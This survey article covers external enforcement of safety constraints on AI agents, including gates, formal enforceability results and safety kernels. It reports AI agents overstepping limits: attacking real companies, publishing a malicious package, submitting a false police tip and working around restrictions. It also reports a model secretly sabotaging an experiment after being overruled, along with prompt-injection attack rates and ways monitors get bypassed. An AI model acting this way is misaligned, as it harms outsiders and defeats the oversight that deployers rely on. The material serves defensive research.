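# Enforcing safety constraints on AI agents that act against their deployers' intentions

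## Agents, deployers and the outsiders who can constrain them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions, usually through software tools. It may send email, move money, run code or fill in forms on other people's websites. Its deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to work and sets its task. Agents sometimes do things their deployers did not intend, and this can harm people who had no part in the arrangement. In July 2026 a Claude model from the AI company Anthropic, while working through practice tasks on randomly selected web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police site, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

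A constraint, or policy, is a rule about which sequences of actions an agent may take. Much of the research on keeping agents within constraints tries to change the agent itself, mainly through training. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead examines systems outside the agent that shape its interactions with others. It compares training an agent to training a driver, and these outside systems to traffic lights and speed cameras. It argues that restricting an agent's interactions also restricts the harm it can do. Many of those who can impose such restrictions are third parties, meaning anyone other than the agent and its deployer who can constrain the agent or is affected by its actions.

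### The working loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's software agent Codex works. Most agents built on language models follow the same pattern. A program on the user's machine, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, then sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

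The model produces only text, so other software has to turn each proposal into an action, and that software can block it. A monitor is a component that observes an agent and judges whether it is breaking a constraint. A gate is a monitor that can also block or replace an action before it takes effect. A monitor can observe the text going into the model, where hostile instructions might arrive, or the trace, which is the sequence of actions the agent has taken so far. A gate belongs between the proposal and its execution, either in the harness or in the tool. A gate in the harness may not cover every tool. For example, the sandbox in Codex, which limits what commands can touch, covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits, so a deployer who adds a payments tool gets whatever checks its supplier built.

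Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses an example that will serve throughout. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, one that sends an email to a given address and one that transfers an amount to a given recipient. It works under three rules:

- It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a cap in any one day.
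- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

To enforce the cap, a gate needs a trusted clock and a running total for each recipient and day. If *s* is the amount already sent to a recipient today and *c* is the cap, the gate allows a new transfer of *v* only when *s* + *v* ≤ *c*. With a cap of $500 and $300 already sent, it allows a transfer of $200 and refuses one of $250. Revocation needs only one stored fact, which the gate checks before each action. The rule on personal data is harder to enforce because no simple test determines whether a paragraph contains any. Something has to read the email and decide, and it will sometimes be wrong.

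### Four reasons an agent departs from its deployer's intentions

An agent may misread its task because instructions always leave something out. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a prompt as a lossy version of what the user has in mind, one that omits unstated requirements and alternatives the user has already rejected. Anthropic gives an example in an assessment published in September 2026. Claude Opus 4.7's target in a cybersecurity exercise was a fictional company, but a misconfiguration had left the exercise connected to the internet. The model found a real company with the same name, recognised that it was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise and attacked it. Anthropic still calls this reckless because the model almost never questioned the assumption.

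An agent may also understand the task and pursue it by forbidden means. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models recognised that they were violating a constraint and went ahead anyway to reach their objective. Anthropic calls a common form of this "persistence", in which the model cannot complete the task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reports that most of the behaviour the company disclosed in October 2026 was of this sort. In the worst case in Anthropic's September assessment, another model, Claude Mythos 5, was given an exercise to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic found no sign that the model had any goal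 beyond the exercise.

Evidence of agents with aims of their own comes mostly from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory where the agent had objected to an experiment and the project lead had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Only one of the eleven other models interfered secretly, in a single run, though open interference was common. These figures should not be taken as rates for ordinary use, because the researchers were searching for scenarios that would produce such failures, and Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The researchers also mention a real case in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The attack could reflect an aim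 of the agent's own, but it could equally be a forbidden means of getting the code accepted, so these categories can be hard to tell apart in practice.

Finally, someone else may hijack the agent through text it reads. The model may follow instructions in an email or web page as if they came from its user, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Even at the lower rate, an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, about 140 of them would give an even chance of at least one success.

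In all four cases the deployer wanted something other than what the agent did. Lynch and colleagues also studied harmful compliance, in which the agent helps a user do harm, for instance by helping a company founder hide a payment from investors. That is a different problem, but an outsider may be unable to tell the two apart. A bank that receives an improper transfer request sees the same request whether or not the deployer wanted it sent.

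### When the cause matters

An enforcer can apply many constraints without knowing why an agent proposed a forbidden action. Ray calls a gate sound if, for every possible stream of proposed actions, the actions that get through comply with the policy. These include streams from an agent that is confused, scheming or under a stranger's control. When the assistant proposes a $250 payment with $200 left under the cap, the gate blocks the payment whether the assistant misread an invoice or obeyed a line in a fraudulent email.

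The causes of an agent's misbehaviour are hard to establish, even for the company that built the model. In July 2026 Anthropic described its cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had attacked real targets because it took them for part of a simulation. By September Anthropic thought instead that the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence against it. It conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own account of what they believed. Anthropic reached this view by rerunning the models from chosen points with altered evidence and examining their internal activations, neither of which a bank or a website operator can do.

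The cause of a violation starts to matter when a gate relies on a fallible judge. Suppose the judge of personal data misses 2% of the leaks an assistant commits by accident. That figure is a poor guide to how many it would miss if an attacker, or the agent itself, had worded the email to get past it. Ray argues formally that a guarantee calibrated on ordinary examples does not carry over to an adversary who can alter what the judge sees.

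How an agent responds to a refusal also matters. A confused assistant may report the refusal and stop, while a persistent one looks for another route. Ray shows that when refusals change an agent's behavior, error rates measured without a gate may not predict what happens once the gate is in place.

Lynch and colleagues distinguish a model that fails to notice a harm from one that notices and proceeds, and argue that the two need different safeguards. Two incidents reflect this distinction. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Comparable clues that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions would probably have helped a lot in the Opus 4.7 incident but little in the Mythos 5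 incident.

### Who the third parties are

No single outsider has both a full view of an agent and full power over it.

| Third party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text going into and out of the model, if it runs the model itself | A tool request before it reaches the harness; the customer's access to the model |
| Hosting company | The account holder, the machines in use and their network connections | The machine or its connection |
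| Tool or website operator | Requests that reach its own service | Those requests, and the account behind them |
| Payment firm | Payer, recipient, amount and time | A transfer, a card or an account |
| Evaluator | Its own tests, and any records a developer opens to it | Its own tests; beyond them it can only report and advise |
| Regulator | What companies disclose or must hand over | Whatever the law allows it to forbid |

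The developer usually has the widest view. Each request that Codex sends includes the conversation so far, with tool results, although in long runs a compressed version replaces the older parts. The model's full reasoning reaches the user's machine only in encrypted form, so OpenAI can read reasoning that the deployer cannot. However, some customers opt into an arrangement under which OpenAI does not retain their data, so it can check their requests at the time but can investigate little afterwards. Codex also works with any compatible model server, as Bolin explains, and a deployer who runs its own server removes the developer's access entirely. When the developer does serve the model, it can block actions as well as monitor them. For example, Anthropic has classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in its coding product. But the models in its cybersecurity incidents were being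 tested, as is standard, without the cyber safeguards that ship with its released models.

A website operator sees much less but can still be effective. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the tip form in Philadelphia arrived with the name and contact fields empty. According to the site's records, it was marked as spam and never forwarded to the police, so the false tip did little damage. The website could stop the tip without knowing that an AI agent had sent it. Anthropic was able to find that out but had not stopped the tip, and the police did not learn of the agent's role until Anthropic told them more than eleven weeks later.

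Payment firms are in a similar position. They don't see an agent's emails or reasoning, but many harmful plans need money at some point. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 tried to pay for a phone number it needed to register an account. The attempt failed, but the model found a free way to continue, so refusing a payment can delay an agent without stopping it.

Evaluators depend on access. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, has an agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, that provides transcripts and allows staff to share confidential information. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that two independent testing organisations published their own analyses after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluator can also be a deployer. Anthropic's *Improving our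 alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it with internet access deliberately enabled.

Governments learned of the October cases largely because Anthropic chose to brief the White House and notify each agency concerned. Prokerala reports that the disclosures led the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems.

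### Preventing violations and punishing them

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many software agents interact, were studying methods of enforcement well before language models could use tools. They distinguish mainly between regimentation and sanctioning. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) defines regimentation as making bad behaviour impossible, which takes away some of the agents' autonomy, while sanctioning only discourages it. For example, a railway can use regimentation by installing barriers that open only for ticket holders, or sanctioning by having guards fine passengers without tickets.

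Regimentation seems better where it is available, but *Governing Governance* (2017) notes two drawbacks. Somebody has to be able to build the barrier, and the barrier doesn't allow justified exceptions, such as a driver breaking the speed limit in an emergency. For the email and payments assistant, a gate that enforces the daily cap is a form of regimentation, and it will block a transfer over the cap even if the user is stranded abroad and needs the money tonight.

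*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes sanctions as leaving the agent free to act and imposing a consequence afterwards to encourage future compliance. This approach fits present-day AI agents poorly, because an assistant has no money of its own to lose and may carry no memory from one task to the next. In practice, people have to act on the assistant's behaviour instead. The deployer can withdraw its access, the developer can change its training (as Anthropic said it was doing after the October disclosures), or a court can penalise a company. None of these measures undoes harm already done, such as the emailing of personal data.

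Sanctioning also requires someone to notice the violation. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, point out that most earlier proposals assumed a monitor that sees every action. They simulated robots moving between offices under a rule against entering an occupied one, with cameras in only some of the corridors. A conventional monitor caught 55% of violations with cameras in 60% of the corridors, and 11% with cameras in 20%. When the monitor also inferred the moves it had missed from those it had seen, it identified 71% of violations at 60% coverage. In a further 10%, it detected that a robot had broken the rule but not which move had broken it.

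Inference of this kind could help banks and website operators, which often see an action's result but not the action itself. But the simulated robots moved at random and did not try to avoid the cameras, so the figures are probably optimistic for an agent that looks for ways around restrictions. Seeing only some of an agent's actions also makes prevention less effective. A bank that enforces the assistant's daily cap on its own accounts has no record of what the assistant sends through a second bank, so it will keep approving transfers to a recipient who has already received the full amount.

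## Which constraints can be enforced by blocking actions

A gate that checks every action an agent proposes and can block any of them still cannot enforce every constraint, because it cannot make the agent act. Computer scientists worked out most of the consequences of this limit for ordinary programs long before language models could use tools, and Ray's 2026 paper adapts their results to agents.

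### Safety and liveness

The theory treats a constraint as the set of traces it permits. A trace may go on forever, and an agent that has stopped is treated as doing nothing from then on. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) gives the usual informal distinction that a safety property forbids some "bad thing", while a liveness property requires some "good thing". For example, "The assistant never transfers more than $500 to one recipient in a day" is a safety property, and "The assistant eventually answers every email" is a liveness property.

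Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formally defined safety in the 1980s. A constraint *P* is a safety property if every trace that violates *P* has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, such that every continuation of it also violates *P*. For example, once the assistant has sent a recipient $501 in a day, it has broken the cap, and nothing it does later changes that.

No finite sequence of actions can violate a liveness property, because the agent could still satisfy it later. For example, an assistant that must eventually answer an email can still do so after ignoring it for a year.

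### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system access controls work this way. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

- A monitor sees only the run in front of it, so the rule has to be one that each run keeps or breaks by itself.
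- A monitor does not know the future. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
- A monitor that rejects a run has to do so after a finite number of steps.

Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

The monitor can be simple. One of Schneider's examples bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and switches to the second when the program first reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts the program. Several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules at once, so a deployer can write each rule separately.

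Because a monitor sees only one run, it cannot exactly enforce rules about what an agent reveals. Suppose a user tells the email assistant to keep an illness from her employer. The assistant could reveal the illness without naming it, for instance by declining every meeting that falls on a clinic day. Whether its emails reveal anything depends on what it would have written had she been well, which the trace does not show. Schneider notes that monitors advertised as preventing leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that rules out leaks. The strictest such rule, which any monitor can enforce, blocks every action. A less extreme rule for the email assistant might be "send the employer nothing about the calendar", which would still block many harmless emails.

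### Holding actions back

Monitors that can do more than halt a program can enforce more rules. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) summarises a hierarchy of monitors that Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied. Each monitor is modelled as an automaton, an abstract machine that reads actions one at a time and can change state after each one. A truncation automaton is Schneider's monitor, which can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can drop single actions and let the program continue, and an insertion automaton can add actions. An edit automaton can both drop and add actions, so it can hold an action back and release it later.

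Edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as "every payment is eventually confirmed". The automaton holds each payment in a buffer and releases it only together with its confirmation, so the trace of executed actions complies even if a confirmation never arrives. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call rules of this type renewal properties. An infinite trace satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so it may violate the rule temporarily as long as it always returns to compliance.

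Buffering only works if the action can be delayed. An email can sit in an outbox for an hour, but an agent often needs the result of one action before it can choose the next, and a buffered action, such as a payment, has no result until it is released. If the automaton holds a payment until it sees a confirmation, and that confirmation is a receipt the recipient issues when the money arrives, the automaton will never release the payment.

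### Gates on actions that cannot be undone

Ray considers gates that can neither reverse an action nor hold it for later, so they must decide on each one immediately. A gate is sound if whatever it lets through complies with the rule. Because a gate that blocks everything is sound, Ray also requires transparency, which means that when a stream of proposed actions complies with the rule, the gate doesn't block or change any of them.

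The theorem covers any constraint that permits at least one trace. A deterministic gate can enforce such a constraint both soundly and transparently if and only if two conditions hold:

- The constraint is a safety property.
- The gate can recognise the permitted partial traces. From its memory, the proposed action and any yes-or-no facts supplied to it, it can work out whether the trace would still be free of violations if the action went ahead.

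These conditions are sufficient because the gate tracks the trace and refuses exactly those actions that would complete a bad prefix. An agent can violate a safety property only by completing a bad prefix, so the actions the gate allows never violate the property. A compliant stream never contains an action that completes a bad prefix, so the gate never interferes with it.

The constraint must be a safety property. Suppose it is not. Then some violating trace has no definite point of violation, which means that every finite beginning of it is also the beginning of some compliant trace. If an agent proposes the actions of this violating trace one by one, the actions up to and including each new proposal match the beginning of a compliant trace. Transparency requires the gate to allow the new action on the compliant trace, and the gate's input is the same in both cases, so it must allow the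 action here too. The gate therefore allows every action, and the whole violating trace gets through.

Enforcing a constraint requires a way to recognise its permitted partial traces, because these are exactly the finite sequences that a sound and transparent gate passes unaltered. Ray shows that a gate that makes random choices still cannot enforce anything beyond safety properties. Letting the gate replace one action with another does not remove this limit either, although a good substitute may be more useful to the user than a refusal.

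The rule that every payment is eventually confirmed fails the test. If the assistant makes a payment and no confirmation comes, the rule is never definitely broken, because the confirmation could still arrive. A transparent gate has to allow the payment, since "pay, then confirm" is a compliant stream. If no confirmation follows, the money is already gone. A deployer could instead require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property that a gate can enforce. But that is a different rule, and some recipients will not confirm money they have not received.

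The assistant's three rules are all safety properties, because each has a definite point of violation.

| Rule | What completes a bad prefix |
|---|---|
| Daily cap per recipient | A transfer that takes the day's total above the cap |
| Nothing sent after revocation | Any email or transfer after the user revokes access |
| No personal data to unapproved recipients | An email that contains personal data and goes to someone not on the list |

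With the simple records described earlier, a gate can detect breaches of the cap and the revocation rule exactly. For the rule on personal data, the theorem holds only if the gate has access to an oracle, a hypothetical test that is always right about whether an email contains personal data. For fallible judges, Ray offers statistical bounds on error rates instead of a guarantee.

### Harm by omission

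An agent can also do harm by failing to act. Suppose the user tells the assistant to pay the rent by the first of the month, and it doesn't. The deadline makes this rule a safety property, because once the date has passed with the rent unpaid, no later action can repair the violation. But blocking actions can't enforce the rule, because it can't make the assistant pay.

Schneider noted that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that no one may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it reaches the limit, though the person waiting still doesn't get the resource.

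Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built this observation into the theory. They divide events into those that an enforcer can prevent, which they call controllable, and those that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. They then compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time.
- After every request, a delivery must follow within three units of time.

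Both rules are safety properties, but only the login rule is enforceable. The enforcer cannot prevent the failure or stop time from passing, but it can refuse logins until enough time has passed. Under the delivery rule, if three ticks pass after a request with no delivery, the rule is not yet broken, because the delivery could still come before the next tick. The next tick breaks the rule, and the enforcer cannot block a tick.

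Basin and colleagues prove that an enforcer of this kind can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. First, every trace that violates the rule must have an initial part that ends in an action the enforcer can block and that no continuation can make compliant. Second, a computer must be able to decide which finite traces could still turn out compliant. Third, a system that has not yet done anything must comply with the rule.

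This is consistent with Ray's theorem that a gate can enforce any safety property whose permitted traces it can recognise, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Ray assumes that every event in the trace is an action the gate can refuse. Basin and colleagues also allow for events that nobody can refuse, which fits deadlines better.

The distinction matters even more for third parties, who usually control only some of an agent's actions. Suppose a bank can see the assistant's emails but can block only its transfers. The bank can enforce "no transfer to anyone to whom the assistant has emailed personal data", because it can block the transfer that would break the rule. It cannot enforce the reverse rule, "no personal data to anyone who has received a transfer", in the same way, because an email would break that rule and the bank cannot block emails. Refusing all transfers would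 prevent violations, but it would also block every legitimate payment.

An enforcer can deal with an omission by blocking other actions until the agent performs the missing one, for instance by refusing all other transfers until the rent is paid. In Schneider's example, a monitor stops a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing. A stronger enforcer, like the insertion automaton, performs the missing action itself, as a bank does when it pays the rent by standing order. This works when the right action is known in advance, such as paying a fixed sum to a fixed landlord. It would not work for a duty to answer customers' questions well, because the enforcer would have to be able to do the agent's job.

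Blocking can also cause omissions, as when the $500 cap stops a $900 rent payment that is due today. Ray's theorem assumes that a refusal has no effect on the world, and Ray says that the theorem does not account for delays and retries. A gate can therefore be sound in Ray's sense and still do harm if someone was depending on the action it blocked.

### Checking whether a rule can ever fire

A gate can enforce a rule that nobody has analysed, because it only has to apply the rule to each action in turn. But the rule may not do what its writer intended. For example, a rule that refuses a transfer only when the day's total is both above $500 and below $50 will never refuse anything, and a deployer who wrote it by mistake would wrongly believe that transfers were capped. An automatic check for rules that can never refuse an action would be useful.

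Ray proves that no program can perform this check for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that go both up and down and can be tested for zero. Two such counters and a finite list of instructions make up a Minsky machine. Ray constructs rules that carry out one of the machine's instructions each time the agent takes a certain action, and that treat the halt instruction as the violation. The rules can then fire if and only if the machine halts, so a program that could check every rule set could also decide whether any Minsky machine halts. That would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can solve.

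A gate can still enforce these rules by blocking a violating action if the agent proposes it, even though nobody can predict whether that will happen.

Ray also describes a more limited rule language in which the check is possible. Its counters can only go up. A rule may compare a counter, or a counter plus the amount now proposed, with a fixed number, but not with another counter. Each recipient has separate counters, and a rule about one recipient may not refer to another's. Two simplifications then make the check finite:

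- Once a counter has passed the largest number that any rule compares it with, its exact value no longer matters. For a $500 cap in whole dollars, the check can treat every total above 500 as 501, which leaves only 502 values to consider.
- Recipients do not affect each other, so if the assistant can break the cap for anyone, it can do so in a trace that involves only one recipient. The check needs to look at just one.

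With these simplifications, the check is in PSPACE, which means the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules. The running time may still grow exponentially.

The restricted language can express much of what deployers want, including spending caps, rate limits, a requirement to authenticate before access and the rule against sending after revocation. Daily limits need no resetting, because each day starts a new counter. But the language can't express a rule that one recipient may never receive more than another, or a cap that gives credit for refunds, because refunds would require the counter to go down.

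Basin and colleagues found a similar boundary for checking whether an enforcer can enforce a given rule at all. A computer can decide this for rules that a finite-state machine can express, and the problem is again in PSPACE. The problem is undecidable for the wider class that includes rules needing a stack, such as a rule that after a failure the system must undo its steps in reverse order before continuing.

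### The argument that containment is uncomputable

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to reach a much broader conclusion. It argues that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human.

No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where *T* cannot hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if *T* halts on *I*. A procedure that could always determine whether a program does harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

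To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, could include any input to such a program. It follows that no algorithm can decide correctly in every case whether to let the superintelligence act. In Neuroscience News' *We Wouldn't Be Able to Control Super Intelligent Machines*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says that an observer could not tell whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which would make the algorithm unusable.

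The proof is correct, and the dispute is about what it implies. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the result concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also questioned the assumption that the AI can run any program, since engineers could build one that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. In their 2021 paper, though not in the 2016 version, Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could help, with an error rate that might be arbitrarily small but never zero.

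### Refusing whatever the gate cannot clear

A gate does not have to solve the problem that Alfonseca and colleagues prove unsolvable. Their checker must evaluate a whole program before it runs and be right both when it permits and when it refuses, but a gate does not have to meet either requirement.

A gate that checks each action when a program attempts it does not need to predict what the program will do. For the program in the proof, the gate can let *T* run and block the harmful action if the program reaches it, without determining whether *T* halts.

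This is harder when a single action contains a whole program, as when a coding agent asks to run a script it has just written. If all of the script's effects pass through the gate, the gate can intercept them while the script runs. Otherwise it has to analyze the script in advance, and the halting problem applies again. The gate can still block any script it has not cleared within a time limit, which also answers Rahwan's worry.

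*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines what a gate can guarantee when it judges programs before they run. For a prohibition, running a program can confirm that it is unsafe, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe program. A gate can still admit every program it must admit and no unsafe ones. This requires *O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*, where *O* is the set of programs it must admit, *A* the set it does admit and *P* the set of safe programs. A gate that always reaches a verdict can meet this requirement exactly when some such set *A* is decidable, meaning that a computer can always determine whether a program belongs to it.

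Several systems in everyday use take this approach. eBPF runs small programs inside an operating system's kernel. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. With proof-carrying code, a program's supplier must also provide a proof that it is safe, so the system receiving the program only has to check the proof.

The gate also rejects some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle proves that some of these rejections are unavoidable. For any set of admission rules that never admits an unsafe program, he constructs a safe program that the rules reject and that is only slightly longer than the code for checking the rules. A time limit on execution makes it decidable whether a program is safe, but a checker that is always right must, in the worst case, take about as long as running the program.

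He also measured how many safe programs a crude rule rejects. He took every possible program with three, four or five states and admitted only those that contained no forbidden operation anywhere, even in parts that would never run. This rule never admitted an unsafe program, but the share of safe programs it admitted fell from 71.9% at three states to 47.3% at five. A better checker could have classified programs this small perfectly, so the rule rejected safe programs because it was simple, not because of a mathematical limit.

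Ordinary programs seldom cause the trouble that the proofs describe. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and tested each by running it for a fixed number of steps. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a test of 128 steps or more missed none. He also tried eight checkers, each against a program designed to do the opposite of what that checker predicted, and only the one that ran the program for the full time allowed was ever right. Code that an agent writes to get past a gate would be more like these programs than the random ones.

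Researchers still disagree about how much a cautious gate would reduce a superintelligence's usefulness. Alfonseca and colleagues rejected restricting an AI to programs that people can verify, arguing that the problems people would want a superintelligence to solve, such as epidemics and climate change, are too complex for such a restricted machine. CSER replied that these problems are not arbitrary, and that solving them does not require a machine that runs arbitrary programs.

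Refusing by default also guarantees only what the rule covers. In the proof, harm is a single labelled operation that a gate could recognise and refuse, but in practice it usually results from several actions that each look permissible. The email assistant could obey its cap, approved list and revocation rule and still persuade the user's colleagues to accept a ruinous deal.

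## Placing the check outside the agent's reach

The results on enforceable constraints assume that every action passes through the gate and that the agent cannot change the gate. In computer security, a gate that meets these conditions is a reference monitor. James Anderson introduced the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, with three requirements:

- The monitor is always invoked. Every action within its remit passes through it, a condition known as complete mediation.
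- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it controls cannot alter or disable it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

### Why a rule in the prompt falls short

Many deployers write their rules into the agent's prompt. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rules meet none of Anderson's requirements. The model can request a tool without applying the rule, so nothing guarantees that the rule is invoked. The model reads the rule in the same stream of text as emails and web pages, so a prompt injection may override it. Finally, nobody can verify how the model will treat the rule in every circumstance.

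Li and colleagues compared agents with operating systems, which have had to contain untrusted programs for decades. Of 116 mechanisms in operating-system textbooks, 65 had no counterpart in agents, and most of those were protections. They conclude that a check must sit outside the model but that this alone is not enough.

A check written in ordinary code, such as a function in the harness that inspects each email, runs the same way every time. But if the check runs in the same process as the agent, sharing its memory, code that the agent runs there may be able to change or skip it. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, argue that this weakness comes from where the check sits, so fixing individual bypasses will not remove it. The argument is strongest for agents that write and run code. An email assistant with two fixed tools has no obvious way to edit its harness unless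 one of the tools has a flaw.

### The safety kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel, who work at the company ARYA Labs, set four requirements for a control that an agent cannot escape:

- The control runs in a separate process. The agent can ask it for decisions but cannot write to its code, settings or records.
- It sits on the only path between the agent and any action that matters, and it decides before the action takes effect.
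- It refuses when something goes wrong. If the control does not answer, or its answer carries an invalid signature, the action does not go ahead. If the agent cannot reach the control at startup, the agent does not start.
- It leaves signed evidence. Each action it allows adds an entry to a log that outsiders can check, and part of the signing uses a key that the control does not hold.

Their safety kernel is a program built to meet these requirements. A request from the agent goes through checkpoints at the network entrance, in the application, at the tool call and in the software that contacts the kernel, and any of the four can block it. If the kernel approves the request, it issues a signed token that expires and works only once, so the agent cannot reuse an old approval.

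Running a check in a separate process does little good if the agent can bypass it. Dobrin and Chmiel discuss a design from a Microsoft community blog in which a separate service decides whether a tool call is allowed. The design relies on the agent's own software to request that decision, so an agent with another route to the tool can skip the check.

It is hard to establish whether a deployment has only one path. The kernel's build fails if a checkpoint is missing, and a background program looks for allowed actions that skipped one. These checks catch mistakes but don't prove that no other route exists. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) acknowledges the same problem for a similar gate. Its guarantee holds if every operation with outside effects waits for the gate's release, but the paper does not prove that this condition is met. The paper places the gate at the one point where the agent's software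 calls tools, and adds a program that scans the code for calls that bypass the gate. The scan cannot inspect third-party code, so it mainly helps against accidental bypasses.

Dobrin and Chmiel tested the kernel on a self-improving AI system that proposes changes to its own components. They built an adversary whose goal was to escape and let it attempt 1,000 changes on a replica of the production system. The kernel blocked all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. With the kill switch on, it blocked another 300 changes, 91 of them harmless. In a separate campaign of 6,240 authorisation requests, which included forged and replayed approvals, no attack succeeded.

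These results cover only the types of attack that Dobrin and Chmiel thought of, and no outside team had yet attacked the kernel. Even if the 704 attempts were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 0.4%. Dobrin and Chmiel also assumed that the adversary could not read the deployer's signing key.

The kernel only partly meets Anderson's requirement that people can verify the monitor. Dobrin and Chmiel used a proof tool to check, for every possible input, the function that decides whether a request may proceed after the kernel has been failing to respond. They only tested the signature checks, the log and the policy evaluation, and tests can miss faults. After they rewrote the kernel in another programming language, their first full comparison on the live system found nine differences in behaviour that sampled tests had missed.

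### Alignment Contracts

In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) prove a guarantee about what a gate lets through. Their example is an agent that a security firm uses to look for weaknesses in a client's websites. The agent may contact only subdomains of example.com, and only with GET and HEAD requests, which normally read from a site without changing it. It may make at most 10,000 requests, may not touch local files or start programs, and may send its reports only to the firm's dashboard.

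The gate treats each attempted effect as an event and admits it only if it passes five checks:

1. The target is in scope.
2. The contract allows this kind of effect.
3. The contract does not forbid it. A prohibition overrides a permission.
4. The budget covers it, by the same running-total test as the assistant's daily cap.
5. Any information that the event is declared to disclose goes to a permitted destination.

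In one worked example, the agent requests a page at api.example.com, and the site redirects it to admin.example-corp.com. The gate allows the original request, whose target is in scope, but blocks the request that follows the redirect. Later, a hidden instruction on a web page leads the agent to try to send its findings to an attacker's site. The gate blocks this because the site is out of scope, so it does not have to detect that the instruction is an attack.

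The theorem states that for every finite sequence of proposed events, the trace of events that the gate admits complies with the contract. This is soundness in Ray's sense, and the proof assumes nothing about the model. An empty trace complies, and the gate adds an event only if it passes all five checks against the trace so far, so the trace still complies after each addition. David and colleagues also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

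The proof is this simple because it assumes the hard parts. Every effect must reach the gate before it happens, the agent must be unable to carry out an effect that the gate has refused, and the gate must read each event correctly. Reading events can be difficult. Encryption hides whether a web request is a GET, so a gate low in the operating system could check the request's destination but not its type. To check the type, the gate has to see the request unencrypted. Domain names can also be misleading, because a name in the client's range may point to another company's server.

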